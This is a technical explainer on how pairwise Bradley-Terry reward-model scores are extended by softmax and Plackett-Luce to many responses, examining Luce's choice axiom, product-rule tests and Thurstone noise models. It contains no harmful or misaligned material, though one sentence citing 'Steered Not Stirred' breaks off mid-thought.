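# From pairwise Bradley-Terry rewards to choice probabilities over many responses

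## How pairwise comparisons become a softmax over many responses

A reward model, usually a neural network, takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. Developers of large language models use these scores to steer training towards responses that people like, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to pick among several finished responses. The reward model learns to assign scores from comparisons, most often judgments of which of two responses is better.

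Many uses of the scores involve more than two responses at once. For example, a system may draw sixteen answers to one question and need a probability for each. The usual step is to apply a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to one. This can introduce an assumption about how people choose from larger sets, which judgments of two responses at a time cannot confirm.

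### Where the comparisons come from

In the basic setup, a paid labeler talks with a model, sees two possible answers to the latest message and marks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several variants. In Anthropic's early work, labelers rated each pair on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, and Anthropic reduced each rating to a binary signal before training. ChatGPT has shown some users two completions side by side, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, also lets visitors declare a tie. Some pairs don't require anyone's opinion. In mathematics, for example, a correct answer can count as the winner over an incorrect one. Human data are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000), so many teams new to the method use judgments by AI models instead.

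Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Each judgment therefore applies only to the set of responses available at that choice (the candidate set), which usually contains two.

Some datasets ask annotators to choose from more than two responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which 3,603 annotators in five countries chose one response out of four. A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), describes the same dataset as more than 200,000 pairwise judgments and fits a pairwise-style model to each participant. A choice from four can be converted into three pairwise wins, one over each rejected response, but the annotator never saw any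 of those pairs alone. The conversion is harmless only if people compare two responses in the same way regardless of which others are shown.

Pairwise data give direct evidence about the pairwise rate, which is the share of judgments in which one response wins over another when the judge sees only those two. This rate can rarely be observed for a single pair. In a table comparing preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues list one annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (169,352 comparisons), and PRISM (27,172). A single judgment gives a rate of either 0% or 100%, which is a poor estimate of the underlying rate. The reward model therefore has to infer the rate from judgments of other, similar pairs, which requires a rule connecting scores to rates.

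### From pairs to scores

Nearly everyone uses the same rule. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the pairwise rate of A over B to

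$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The odds of A beating B, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are then $e^{r_A-r_B}$, so the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the scores. If A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, the odds are 7 to 3 and A wins 70% of the time. With equal scores A wins half the time, and with a lead of about 2.2 it wins 90% of the time.

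To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives this as the standard design. Training then shows the network a prompt with a winning response $w$ and a losing response $l$, and adjusts it to make the loss

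$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

as small as possible on average. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed verdict, so a small loss means the verdicts came as no surprise. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling from pairs. Statisticians will recognise ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

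Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 70 choose A. Let $p$ be the model's current probability that A wins. Under the loss, each vote for A pushes the gap between A's score and B's score up with strength $1-p$, and each vote for B pushes it down with strength $p$. If the scores start equal, $p$ is 0.5, so the upward pushes total 35, the downward pushes total 15, and the gap widens. The pushes balance when $70(1-p)=30p$, which gives $p=0.7$ and a gap of $\ln(7/3)$. Training reproduces the observed rate exactly when there is one pair and the gap is free to vary, but it may not be able to match every rate when many pairs share responses.

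The loss contains only the difference $r_w-r_l$, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the predicted rates nor the loss. Because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also changes nothing. The comparisons therefore cannot show that a poem with a score of 3 is better than a tax calculation with a score of 1. Roitman warns that the absolute reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on comparisons kept out of training, and by downstream behaviour, rather than by its raw scores.

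Pairwise data leave the zero point of the reward scale open, but they fix its unit. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but changes the 7-to-3 odds to 49 to 9, which raises the 70% rate to 84%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free" because only differences count, but that term is loose, since the size of the differences matters too.

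### From scores to many responses

Now let the candidate set hold $N$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$. The softmax gives response $i$ the probability

$$P(i \text{ is picked}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+\dots+e^{r_N}}.$$

A response's softmax value can be read as its first-choice share, the probability that it is chosen as the best of the set. Take three responses A, B and C with scores $\ln 7$, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 2$, or about 1.95, 1.10 and 0.69. Their exponentials are 7, 3 and 2, which add up to 12, so the first-choice shares are 58%, 25% and 17%. The ratio of A's share to B's is 7 to 3, the same as it would be without C.

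The Plackett-Luce model extends this from a single pick to a full ranking. It picks the best response by a softmax over all the candidates, removes it, picks the next best by a softmax over those left, and continues to the end. For a ranking that puts response $\pi(1)$ first, $\pi(2)$ second and so on, the probability is

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e^{r_{\pi(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{r_{\pi(j)}}}.$$

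In the example, the order A, B, C has probability 7/12 × 3/5 × 1, or 35%. The last factor is always 1, since only one response is left by then. With $N=2$ just the first factor remains,

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The pairwise rates also survive inside longer rankings. Three of the six possible orders of A, B and C put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and their probabilities of 35%, 23.3% and 11.7% add up to 70%.

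The softmax over many responses reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two, but fitting pairwise comparisons does not establish that the softmax holds for larger sets. That requires a further assumption, Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options are the same in every set that contains both.

### Where the softmax turns up

Some current work fits the softmax to choices or rankings among several candidates. *Steered Not Stirred*, by Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*

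One paper fits a Plackett-Luce model to rankings of small groups of samples to learn how best to combine several easily obtained reward signals into one. In online retail, *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) moves from Bradley-Terry to Plackett-Luce because its AI-generated product images come in sets, and the goal is to rank every liked image above every disliked one.

A softmax can also select among candidate responses when the system is already in use. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead picks one of the N at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores divided by an adjustable number called the temperature. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) builds on this method.

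The softmax also appears, less visibly, as the destination of reward-based training. The standard RLHF objective rewards high scores and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a coefficient $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

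Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution is a softmax over every response the model could write, weighted by how likely the starting model was to write it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise treats the objective of current reinforcement learning algorithms as implicitly setting a target distribution that reweights responses by reward. *GFlowRL* (2026) makes the target explicit and trains a model to sample its reasoning from a softmax of rewards, so that probability does not concentrate on one solution.

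### A prediction or a rule

These uses share a formula but give it different meanings. In one interpretation, the softmax predicts the share of people who would pick each response if shown all of them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) relies on this interpretation. It starts with a case where 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the first response, so its output would not reflect the preference of nearly half the labelers. The paper's remedy, preference matching, adds a term to the training objective that makes the optimal policy equal to the softmax of the rewards over all possible responses.

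With two responses, that target is 51% and 49%, and the labelers' votes support it directly. With thousands of responses, the target matches people's preferences only if Plackett-Luce describes how people choose. The experiments do not test this. Xiao and colleagues report that their method cut the divergence for the language model Llama-2-7B from 2.23 to 1.57, but that divergence measures the distance between the tuned model and the reward model's own softmax. No one compared either distribution with people's choices from large sets. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also uses Plackett-Luce to describe people, but more flexibly, by giving each type of user a separate reward function and treating the population as a mixture of Plackett-Luce choosers.

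The softmax can also be read as only a rule for assigning probabilities to responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* justifies it as a way to trade reward against distance from the original model, and its proofs don't depend on human comparisons. In *GFlowRL* the reward can be the share of unit tests that a program passes, so it would be odd to interpret the softmax probabilities as the fractions of people who prefer each program. Such a rule can't be true or false, so we judge it by the reward, diversity or safety of the responses it produces.

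The two readings differ in how the temperature can be set. Someone who uses the softmax as a rule may choose whichever temperature gives the best results, but someone who uses it to predict choices must leave the temperature alone, because the pairwise data have already fixed the unit of the scores. Halving the temperature would turn the 70% rate of the earlier example into 84%, even for two responses. Sargood and colleagues use both readings in turn, which is legitimate. They assume that rankings follow Plackett-Luce in order to learn a reward, then steer generation by the exponential of that reward at a strength they choose. It is a mistake, though, to adopt the softmax as a rule and then report its output as public opinion, for instance by saying that a quarter of people would choose B because the formula gave B 25%.

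The predictive reading is the one that data could contradict. It raises the questions of what the softmax predicts as the candidate set grows, for example when two responses are nearly the same, whether the choices of people and of the AI models that now often judge in their place match those predictions, and what we can still learn from the fitted scores if they don't. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book gives reason to doubt the match. It says that preferences drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the material is complex. The data can conflict with the model even if judges only ever see two responses at a time, because four responses have six pairwise rates between them but their scores supply only three independent differences.

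## The assumption that carries pairwise odds to larger sets

In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the choice axiom, which links the choices people make from different sets drawn from the same options. Here $P_S(i)$ is the share of first choices that response $i$ receives from the candidate set $S$, and $p(i,j)$ is the rate at which $i$ is chosen over $j$ when only those two are compared.

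### Two forms of the axiom

In its odds form, the axiom holds that for every set $S$ containing both $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{P_S(i)}{P_S(j)} = \frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)}.$$

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses are available. If people favour A over B by 7 to 3 when they see only those two, then from any larger set containing both, they still pick A seven times for every three times they pick B. Adding a response can reduce how often people pick A and B, but only by the same proportion for each.

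The two-stage form concerns a set $S$ that lies inside a larger set $T$. For every response $i$ in $S$,

$$P_T(i) = P_T(S)\times P_S(i),$$

where $P_T(S)$ is the chance that the pick from $T$ falls somewhere in $S$. It is as if people first narrowed $T$ down to $S$ and then chose from $S$ alone. In the earlier example with exponentiated scores of 7, 3 and 2, the pick falls on A or B with probability 10/12, and A beats B with probability 7/10, which gives A its 7/12. Narrowing to A and C first gives 9/12 × 7/9, which is 7/12 again.

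If every response has a positive probability of being chosen from every set that contains it, both forms are equivalent to a softmax over scores. The proof takes three steps.

1. A softmax satisfies the two-stage form, because
$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{T}e^{r_j}} = \frac{\sum_{S}e^{r_j}}{\sum_{T}e^{r_j}}\times\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{S}e^{r_j}}.$$
2. The two-stage form implies the odds form. Take $S$ to be the pair $i$ and $j$, write the equation once for each of them, and divide. The factor $P_T(S)$ cancels.
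3. The odds form implies a softmax. Let $U$ be the set of all the responses and define $r_i=\ln P_U(i)$. The odds of $i$ over $j$ are the same in $S$ as in $U$, so they equal $e^{r_i}/e^{r_j}$. The shares in $S$ are therefore proportional to the exponentiated scores, and since they add up to one, they are the softmax.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) shows what the two-stage form implies without the condition that every share is positive. People behave as if they first discarded every response except those tied for best under some fixed preference, then applied a softmax to those that remained. With the condition, a plain softmax applies to every response, so even gibberish gets a small positive share, and these shares can add up when a large set contains a lot of it.

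### From pairwise rates to first-choice shares

The odds form also turns pairwise rates into shares directly, with no need to fit scores. The shares in a set add up to one, so if we divide each of them by $P_S(i)$, the results add up to $1/P_S(i)$. Each result is a ratio of two shares, which the axiom equates with pairwise odds. Hence

$$P_S(i) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j\in S}\; p(j,i)/p(i,j)},$$

where the term for $i$ itself is 1. For A in the example, the sum is 1 + 3/7 + 2/7, or 12/7, and the share is 7/12 as before.

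Now take a response that beats each of $N-1$ equally good rivals 70% of the time. Each rival adds 3/7 to the sum, so the share is $7/(3N+4)$. That is 70% with two candidates, 44% with four, 13% with sixteen and 4% with sixty-four. The response remains the single most popular one, since each of its 63 rivals gets only about 1.5%, but 96% of choices go to something else. Stronger favourites hold out longer:

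| Candidates | Wins 70% of pairs | Wins 90% of pairs | Wins 99% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 44% | 75% | 97% |
| 16 | 13% | 37.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 4% | 12.5% | 61% |

To get half the choices in a set of 64, a response needs odds of 63 to 1 against each rival, which is a pairwise win rate of 98.4%. Predictions for large sets therefore depend on win rates close to 100%, where a small error in the rate produces a large error in the odds. In a set of 64, a response that wins 98% of its pairs gets 44% of the choices, while one that wins 99% gets 61%. It would be hard to distinguish those two win rates from a hundred judgments of a pair.

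These figures depend on the axiom and could be different without it. For example, if the same 70% of people preferred a response to every one of its rivals, it would get 70% of first choices no matter how many rivals it had.

### Testing the pairwise rates

Some of what the axiom implies can be checked with pairs alone. If each response has a single score, the odds around any circle of three responses must multiply to 1:

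$$\frac{p(A,B)}{p(B,A)}\times\frac{p(B,C)}{p(C,B)}\times\frac{p(C,A)}{p(A,C)} = e^{r_A-r_B}\,e^{r_B-r_C}\,e^{r_C-r_A} = 1.$$

This is the product rule, which appears without a name in Luce's 1959 book. Equivalently, a circular outcome such as "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" can occur by chance, but it is exactly as likely as the circle in the other direction.

The product rule is also sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model when every pairwise rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. We can give one response, the reference, a score of 0 and set every other response's score to its log-odds of beating the reference. Applying the product rule to $i$, $j$ and the reference then makes the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ equal to $r_i-r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. So these rates fit the model if and only if every triple satisfies the product rule.

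Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C should then be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a rate of 84%. If the observed rate is 75%, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 49/27, or about 1.8, instead of the required 1, and no three scores reproduce all three rates. The rates still rank A above B and B above C consistently, so only their sizes conflict.

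Hamilton and colleagues recount Thomas Jech's 1983 argument for the rule. Suppose we can compare A with C only through B. We count a win for A when A beats B and B beats C, count a win for C when both results go the other way, and count nothing otherwise. The odds of A over C are then the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Jech took this to be the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold". The method is a sensible way to fill in a missing comparison, but the argument gives no reason why a direct comparison should agree with the result.

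Many of the conditions on triples are redundant. Sixteen responses have 120 pairwise rates and 560 triples, but their scores have only 15 free differences, so only 105 conditions are independent. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"*, give the general count for $n$ responses as $(n-1)(n-2)/2$. It is enough to check the triples that include one fixed reference response.

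### Why the test stops at pairs

Even if the pairwise rates fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, they don't show that the choice axiom holds or that the softmax will work for sixteen responses. The axiom relates choices from different sets, and in pairwise data no two sets share more than one response. In the two-stage form, the only sets inside a pair are the pair itself and single responses, and for those the equation reduces to $p(i,j)=p(i,j)$. Any pairwise rates satisfy it, including rates that violate Bradley-Terry badly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, call the axiom vacuous for binary choice. They add that the product rule, which is sufficient for pairs, is not sufficient when data from all sets are available. The rule constrains only choices from pairs, so it places no limit on what people pick from three responses.

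Pairwise choice rates do not determine choices from larger sets, even under a long-established model of how people choose. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that people pick whichever option comes out highest at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, studied models of this kind in which every option's noise is independent and has the same distribution. One such distribution, the double exponential, produces the softmax for sets of every size. Reversing the sign of that noise changes the choice probabilities for sets of three but leaves every pairwise rate the same, because a pairwise choice depends only on the difference between two noise terms.

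Two contests show the contrast. In both, each response draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution, the standard model for the time until a random event. In the first contest, a response with score $r$ has an average time of $e^{-r}$, and the shortest time wins. In the second, its average time is $e^{r}$, and the longest time wins. The contests give identical odds when there are two responses. But with three responses whose exponentiated scores are 7, 3 and 2, response A, which has the 7, wins the first contest 58% of the time and the second 62% of the time.

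The difference grows with the set. Return to the response that beats each equal rival 70% of the time. In the second contest it wins if all the rivals run out of time before it does, which has probability

$$\prod_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{k}{k+3/7}.$$

This is 70% for two candidates, 50% for four, 27% for sixteen and 15% for sixty-four. The softmax gave 44%, 13% and 4% for the three larger sets. The two models give the same probabilities for every pair, so no amount of pairwise data could help choose between 15% and 4%.

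Yellott also showed that, within this family of models, the ambiguity disappears once people choose from three options as well as from two, because only double exponential noise then matches the choice axiom.

### Which sets can test the axiom

Luce's original theorem needs data on all possible sets, and the product rule needs data on all pairs, but real datasets seldom contain either. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give a condition that works for any collection of sets, which they call the General Product Rule. It applies to cycles of responses that return to their starting point, where each response and the next appeared together in some observed set. Each step in a cycle has a ratio, which is the ratio of the two responses' shares in that set. The rule requires these ratios to multiply to 1 around every cycle. A single list of scores can reproduce all the data through the softmax if and only if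 this condition holds.

The proof extends the one for pairs. We fix a reference response and score any other response by multiplying the observed ratios along a chain that leads to the reference. Two different chains between the same responses form a cycle, so by the rule, both give the same score.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm illustrate this with four responses and four observed sets: A, B and C together, and each of them paired with D. The odds form of the axiom can't be tested on these sets because no two of them share two responses. The product rule can't be tested either, because the three pairs don't form a circle. But the data can still be inconsistent with the softmax. If A beats D 80% of the time and B beats D 60% of the time, the softmax requires the odds of A over B to be 4 divided by 1.5, or 8 to 3. If people choosing among A, B and C pick A and B equally often, no scores fit all the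 data.

Other collections of comparisons can't refute the assumption, whatever the results. Suppose a team compares fifteen new answers with one baseline answer and never with each other. This "star" design contains no cycles, so Bradley-Terry scores fit any fifteen rates perfectly, and the perfect fit is no evidence for the model. The same fifteen rates still determine a unique softmax prediction for every set drawn from the sixteen answers, though the data could not have contradicted any of these predictions. Chains of observed sets connecting the responses are enough to make predictions, but testing the model also requires a cycle.

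If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, the model cannot predict choices between the groups, because adding a constant to every score in one group does not change how well the model fits the data. For the same reason, a reward model's scores can include a different constant for each prompt.

Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, who arrived at the same general condition independently, count the separate equations a collection provides. The count is the sum of the sizes of all the observed sets, minus the number of sets and the number of responses, plus the number of connected groups. The star of fifteen pairs gives 30 − 15 − 16 + 1 = 0. Observing all 120 pairs gives 105 equations, all about pairs. If the team instead keeps its star and also asks people to choose from all sixteen answers together, it gets 15 equations, each comparing pairwise odds with odds in the larger set. The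 larger set needs many judgments because fifteen ratios must be estimated from it, but it tests the step from pairs to sets, which the other 105 pairs would not test.

Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues also identify cases where the familiar conditions suffice. If the data include every pair and some larger sets, the product rule and IIA together are enough. If every observed set contains the same default option, such as a baseline answer, IIA alone is enough.

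### Luce's reasons and their limits

Luce's first reason, as Hamilton and colleagues summarise it, began with the observation that people often choose in stages, narrowing the options to a group and then choosing within it. He accepted that for complex choices the final result probably depends on which groups people form along the way. But he argued that the result of a simple two-stage decision should not depend on the grouping, which is the two-stage form of the axiom. This restates the axiom more than it defends it, and the exception for complex choices is large. For example, someone faced with sixteen long answers may well throw out the ones with factual errors, then the ones that ramble, and compare only what remains.

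In 1977 Luce offered a different defence, calling the axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". He saw it as the natural probabilistic version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's principle, also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's principle says that, when choices involve no randomness, the best option in a large set should also be the best in any smaller set drawn from it that includes that option. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that the choice axiom is equivalent to Arrow's condition on which options people ever choose, together with a rule about how often they choose each of those.

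Their result supports Luce's phrase but does little to justify the softmax. When every response has a positive share, people sometimes choose each option in a set, so Arrow's condition holds automatically. The justification then rests entirely on the rule about frequencies, which is much less compelling than Arrow's condition as a standard of rationality.

Yellott found a weaker premise that also suffices. A person should be as likely to take coffee when choosing one serving from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk as when choosing one from ten identical servings of each. In a Thurstone model with independent noise, this requirement forces the noise to be double exponential, and the choice axiom follows. But the model must give each of the ten identical cups its own separate noise, as if the drinker judged each one afresh. The premise also covers only sets in which every option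 is multiplied equally, so it doesn't cover ten coffees beside one tea, or ten rewordings of one answer beside a single different answer.

Removing C from the set changes the shares of A and B according to ordinary conditional probability, as if we had learned that the person did not pick C. In the example with shares of 58%, 25% and 17%, the 17% who would have chosen C must split 7 to 3 between A and B once C is gone, the same ratio as everyone else. The axiom therefore doesn't allow C's supporters to split in any other ratio. But they might nearly all prefer B, perhaps because B resembles C, and then removing C would change the odds between A and B.

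## Why pairwise rates do not fix the probabilities over larger sets

Suppose that half the people in a group rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and the other half rank them c, b, a. Each person always picks their highest-ranked response from whatever is on offer. Because the two rankings are the reverse of each other, every pairwise rate is 50%. The Bradley-Terry model fits these rates exactly with three equal scores, and the softmax gives each response a third of the first choices. But when people choose from all three responses, half pick a, half pick c, and nobody picks b.

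A group like this is plausible. If a is a brief answer, b a medium one and c a long one, people who want brevity and people who want detail may well agree that b is second best.

Groups with the same pairwise rates can make different first choices, even when every pair of responses splits the group in half. If all six orders of a, b and c are equally common, each response gets a third of the first choices, as the softmax predicts. If half the people rank b, a, c and the other half rank c, a, b, then b and c each get half the first choices and a gets none. We learn from pairwise votes how many people prefer b to a and how many prefer b to c, but not how many prefer b to both. Only those people will pick b from the set of three, and they could be anything from nobody to half the group.

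### How far the shares can range

*Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) gives the standard definition of a population of rankings, which assigns a share of the population to every strict ranking of the options. An option's first-choice share in a set $S$ is the total share of the rankings that place it above everything else in $S$. The definition also fits one person whose ranking varies from judgment to judgment. Its main restriction is that the mix of rankings must be the same for every set people see. The Plackett-Luce model is one such population, since it gives every ranking a probability.

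For any population of rankings, the pairwise rates limit the first-choice share of response $i$ from above and below:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j\neq i}p(j,i)\Big)\;\le\;P_S(i)\;\le\;\min_{j\neq i}\,p(i,j).$$

The upper limit holds because anyone who ranks $i$ first also prefers it to each rival, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest pairwise rate. The lower limit holds because anyone who doesn't rank $i$ first prefers at least one rival to it. Adding up the rates at which $i$ loses to each rival therefore counts each of these people at least once, so their share can't exceed that sum.

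Suppose a response beats each of 15 equally good rivals 70% of the time. Its loss rates add up to 450%, so the lower limit on its share of first choices is 0, and the upper limit is 70%. Both can occur. If 70% of people rank the response first, 30% rank it last, and everyone orders the rivals at random, it gets 70% of the first choices. If instead half the people rank it fifth and half rank it sixth, again with the rivals in random order, it gets no first choices. It still beats each rival 70% of the time, because it beats 11 of the 15 in fifth place and 10 in sixth. The softmax share of 13% is one possibility between these extremes.

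The pairwise rates do fix the average number of rivals that people place above the response. This average is the sum of the response's loss rates, which is 4.5 in both populations. The first-choice share is the proportion of people who place no rival above the response, and it can vary widely for the same average.

Once a response's loss rates add up to less than 100%, the lower limit rises above 0, and the range then narrows as the response gets stronger or the set gets smaller. These are the possible first-choice shares of a response that has the same win rate against every rival, when the rivals are equally good:

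| Candidates | Wins 70% of pairs | Wins 90% of pairs | Wins 99% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10–70% | 70–90% | 97–99% |
| 16 | 0–70% | 0–90% | 85–99% |
| 64 | 0–70% | 0–90% | 37–99% |

If a favourite beats each of 15 rivals 99% of the time, the probability that it is chosen from all 16 candidates can be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The softmax gives 87%, which implies that the 1% of people who prefer one rival to the favourite are mostly different from the 1% who prefer another, so the losses add up. If the same 1% prefer every rival to the favourite, its share stays at 99%.

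The rates between the rivals can narrow the range further. Suppose $i$ ties with both $j$ and $k$, but everyone prefers $j$ to $k$. Anyone who prefers $k$ to $i$ then also prefers $j$ to $i$, so adding $k$ takes no first choices away from $i$. Its share of first choices among the three is exactly 50%, although the general limits allow anything from 0 to 50%.

Some pairwise rates can't come from any population of rankings. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 70% of the time. These rates add up to 210%, but any ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so the rates from a population of rankings can't total more than 200%. It is hard to find a complete list of such limits with no redundant entries. Kono and colleagues noted in 2023 that, for data on pairs alone, this had been an open problem since the 1980s.

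### Scores with random noise

The limits are wide because a population can contain any mixture of rankings. Thurstone's model is much more restrictive. It adds independent noise to each response's fixed score, and the response with the highest total wins. If three responses tie in every pair, they must have equal scores, and each gets a third of the first choices whatever the shape of the noise. But when the scores differ, the shares in larger sets still depend on that shape.

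The noise that produces the softmax is the double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel noise term $G$ is at most $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. To see why it works, we can convert each total into a waiting time,

$$T_i = e^{-(r_i+G_i)},$$

so that the highest total becomes the shortest time. The chance that $T_i$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t\,e^{r_i}}$, which makes it an exponential waiting time with an average of $e^{-r_i}$. Response $i$ wins if its time runs out at some moment $t$ while all the others are still running. Adding up over all possible moments gives

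$$P_S(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{r_i}e^{-t\,e^{r_i}}\prod_{j\neq i}e^{-t\,e^{r_j}}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}.$$

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023) prove in *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* that the same argument extends to complete rankings. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the first response finishes, the others continue as if they had just started. The finishing order therefore follows the Plackett-Luce model.

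Choice probabilities over larger sets also depend on the noise distribution. In the earlier example, where one response beats each of 15 equal rivals 70% of the time, that response gets 13% of first choices with Gumbel noise, 19% with normal noise, and 27% with Gumbel noise whose sign is reversed. All three models reproduce every pairwise rate in the example exactly. The difference comes mostly from how often a response gets a very large upward draw. Such draws are most common with Gumbel noise, so there is a good chance that at least one of the 15 rivals gets a draw large enough to overtake the favourite.

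Reversed Gumbel noise describes a plausible way of choosing, in which a reader discards the worst response, then the worst of those left, until one remains. At each step, the chance of discarding a response is proportional to $e^{-r}$. This matches the contest in which the longest waiting time wins, because a response drops out when its waiting time ends. With two responses, discarding the worse is the same as picking the better, so the reader's pairwise rates follow Bradley-Terry exactly. But with sixteen responses, the reader ends up with the favourite 27% of the time, about twice as often as someone who chooses directly by a softmax.

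Luce found in 1959, as Yellott recounts, that no model with independent noise of this kind can satisfy the choice axiom both when people pick the highest total and when they pick the lowest, unless every option is equally likely to be chosen. Gumbel noise isn't symmetric, so picking the lowest total instead of the highest changes the model.

### What singles out Gumbel noise

Yellott's 1977 theorem concerns which noise distributions make Thurstone's model equivalent to the choice axiom, meaning that both allow exactly the same sets of choice probabilities as the scores vary. The noise terms must be independent and identically distributed, and the difference between two of them must have a continuous distribution that covers every real number.

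For pairs, only the difference between the two noise terms matters. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that the model is equivalent to the choice axiom for pairs if and only if this difference follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry formula. Gumbel noise meets this condition, and so does reversed Gumbel noise. Yellott points to another solution, found by R. G. Laha, that is related to neither and has a formula that fills a page. By contrast, no other noise in this family can reproduce all the pairwise predictions of normal noise, though in practice these are almost identical to Bradley-Terry's.

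Once we also consider choices from three options, only Gumbel noise still fits. This is because an option must now beat two rivals at once, and its own noise term enters both comparisons. How the two noise differences vary together therefore depends on features of the noise, such as its asymmetry, that disappear in a single difference.

The theorem compares whole models, so a particular set of three responses may not identify the noise distribution. If the three have equal scores, each is chosen with probability one third under every noise distribution, so no amount of data on that set could favour one distribution over another. Even with unequal scores, the data don't determine the location or spread of the Gumbel distribution. Shifting the noise doesn't change the choice probabilities, and stretching it only changes the units of the scores.

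Yellott conjectured in 1977 that choices from three options would identify the noise in every such model, but published a counterexample the following year. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* shows that for any number $n$, there are two noise distributions of different types that give equivalent models for all sets of up to $n$ options but not for sets of $n+1$. The result for Gumbel noise still stands, but if the true noise has some other shape, a model that correctly predicts choices from three options may fail with four.

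Yellott proved that the noise must be Gumbel if making $k$ copies of every option, such as coffee, tea and milk, is to leave each option's total share of choices unchanged for any $k$. With $k$ copies, an option's best copy has the option's score plus the largest of $k$ noise terms. For Gumbel noise, that largest term follows the original distribution shifted up by $\ln k$. Every option gains the same amount, so the shares don't change. With normal noise, the largest of many terms varies less and less as $k$ grows, so the option with the highest score eventually wins almost every time.

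Both theorems depend on independent noise. Without it, Yellott wrote, there is "no hope" of identifying the noise distribution from choices. One obstacle is that adding the same random amount to every option never changes which one wins. Independence also poorly describes people with different tastes. Someone who likes the brief answer more than most people do will probably like the long one less, so the deviations from the average scores are not independent.

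### What comparisons of three can add

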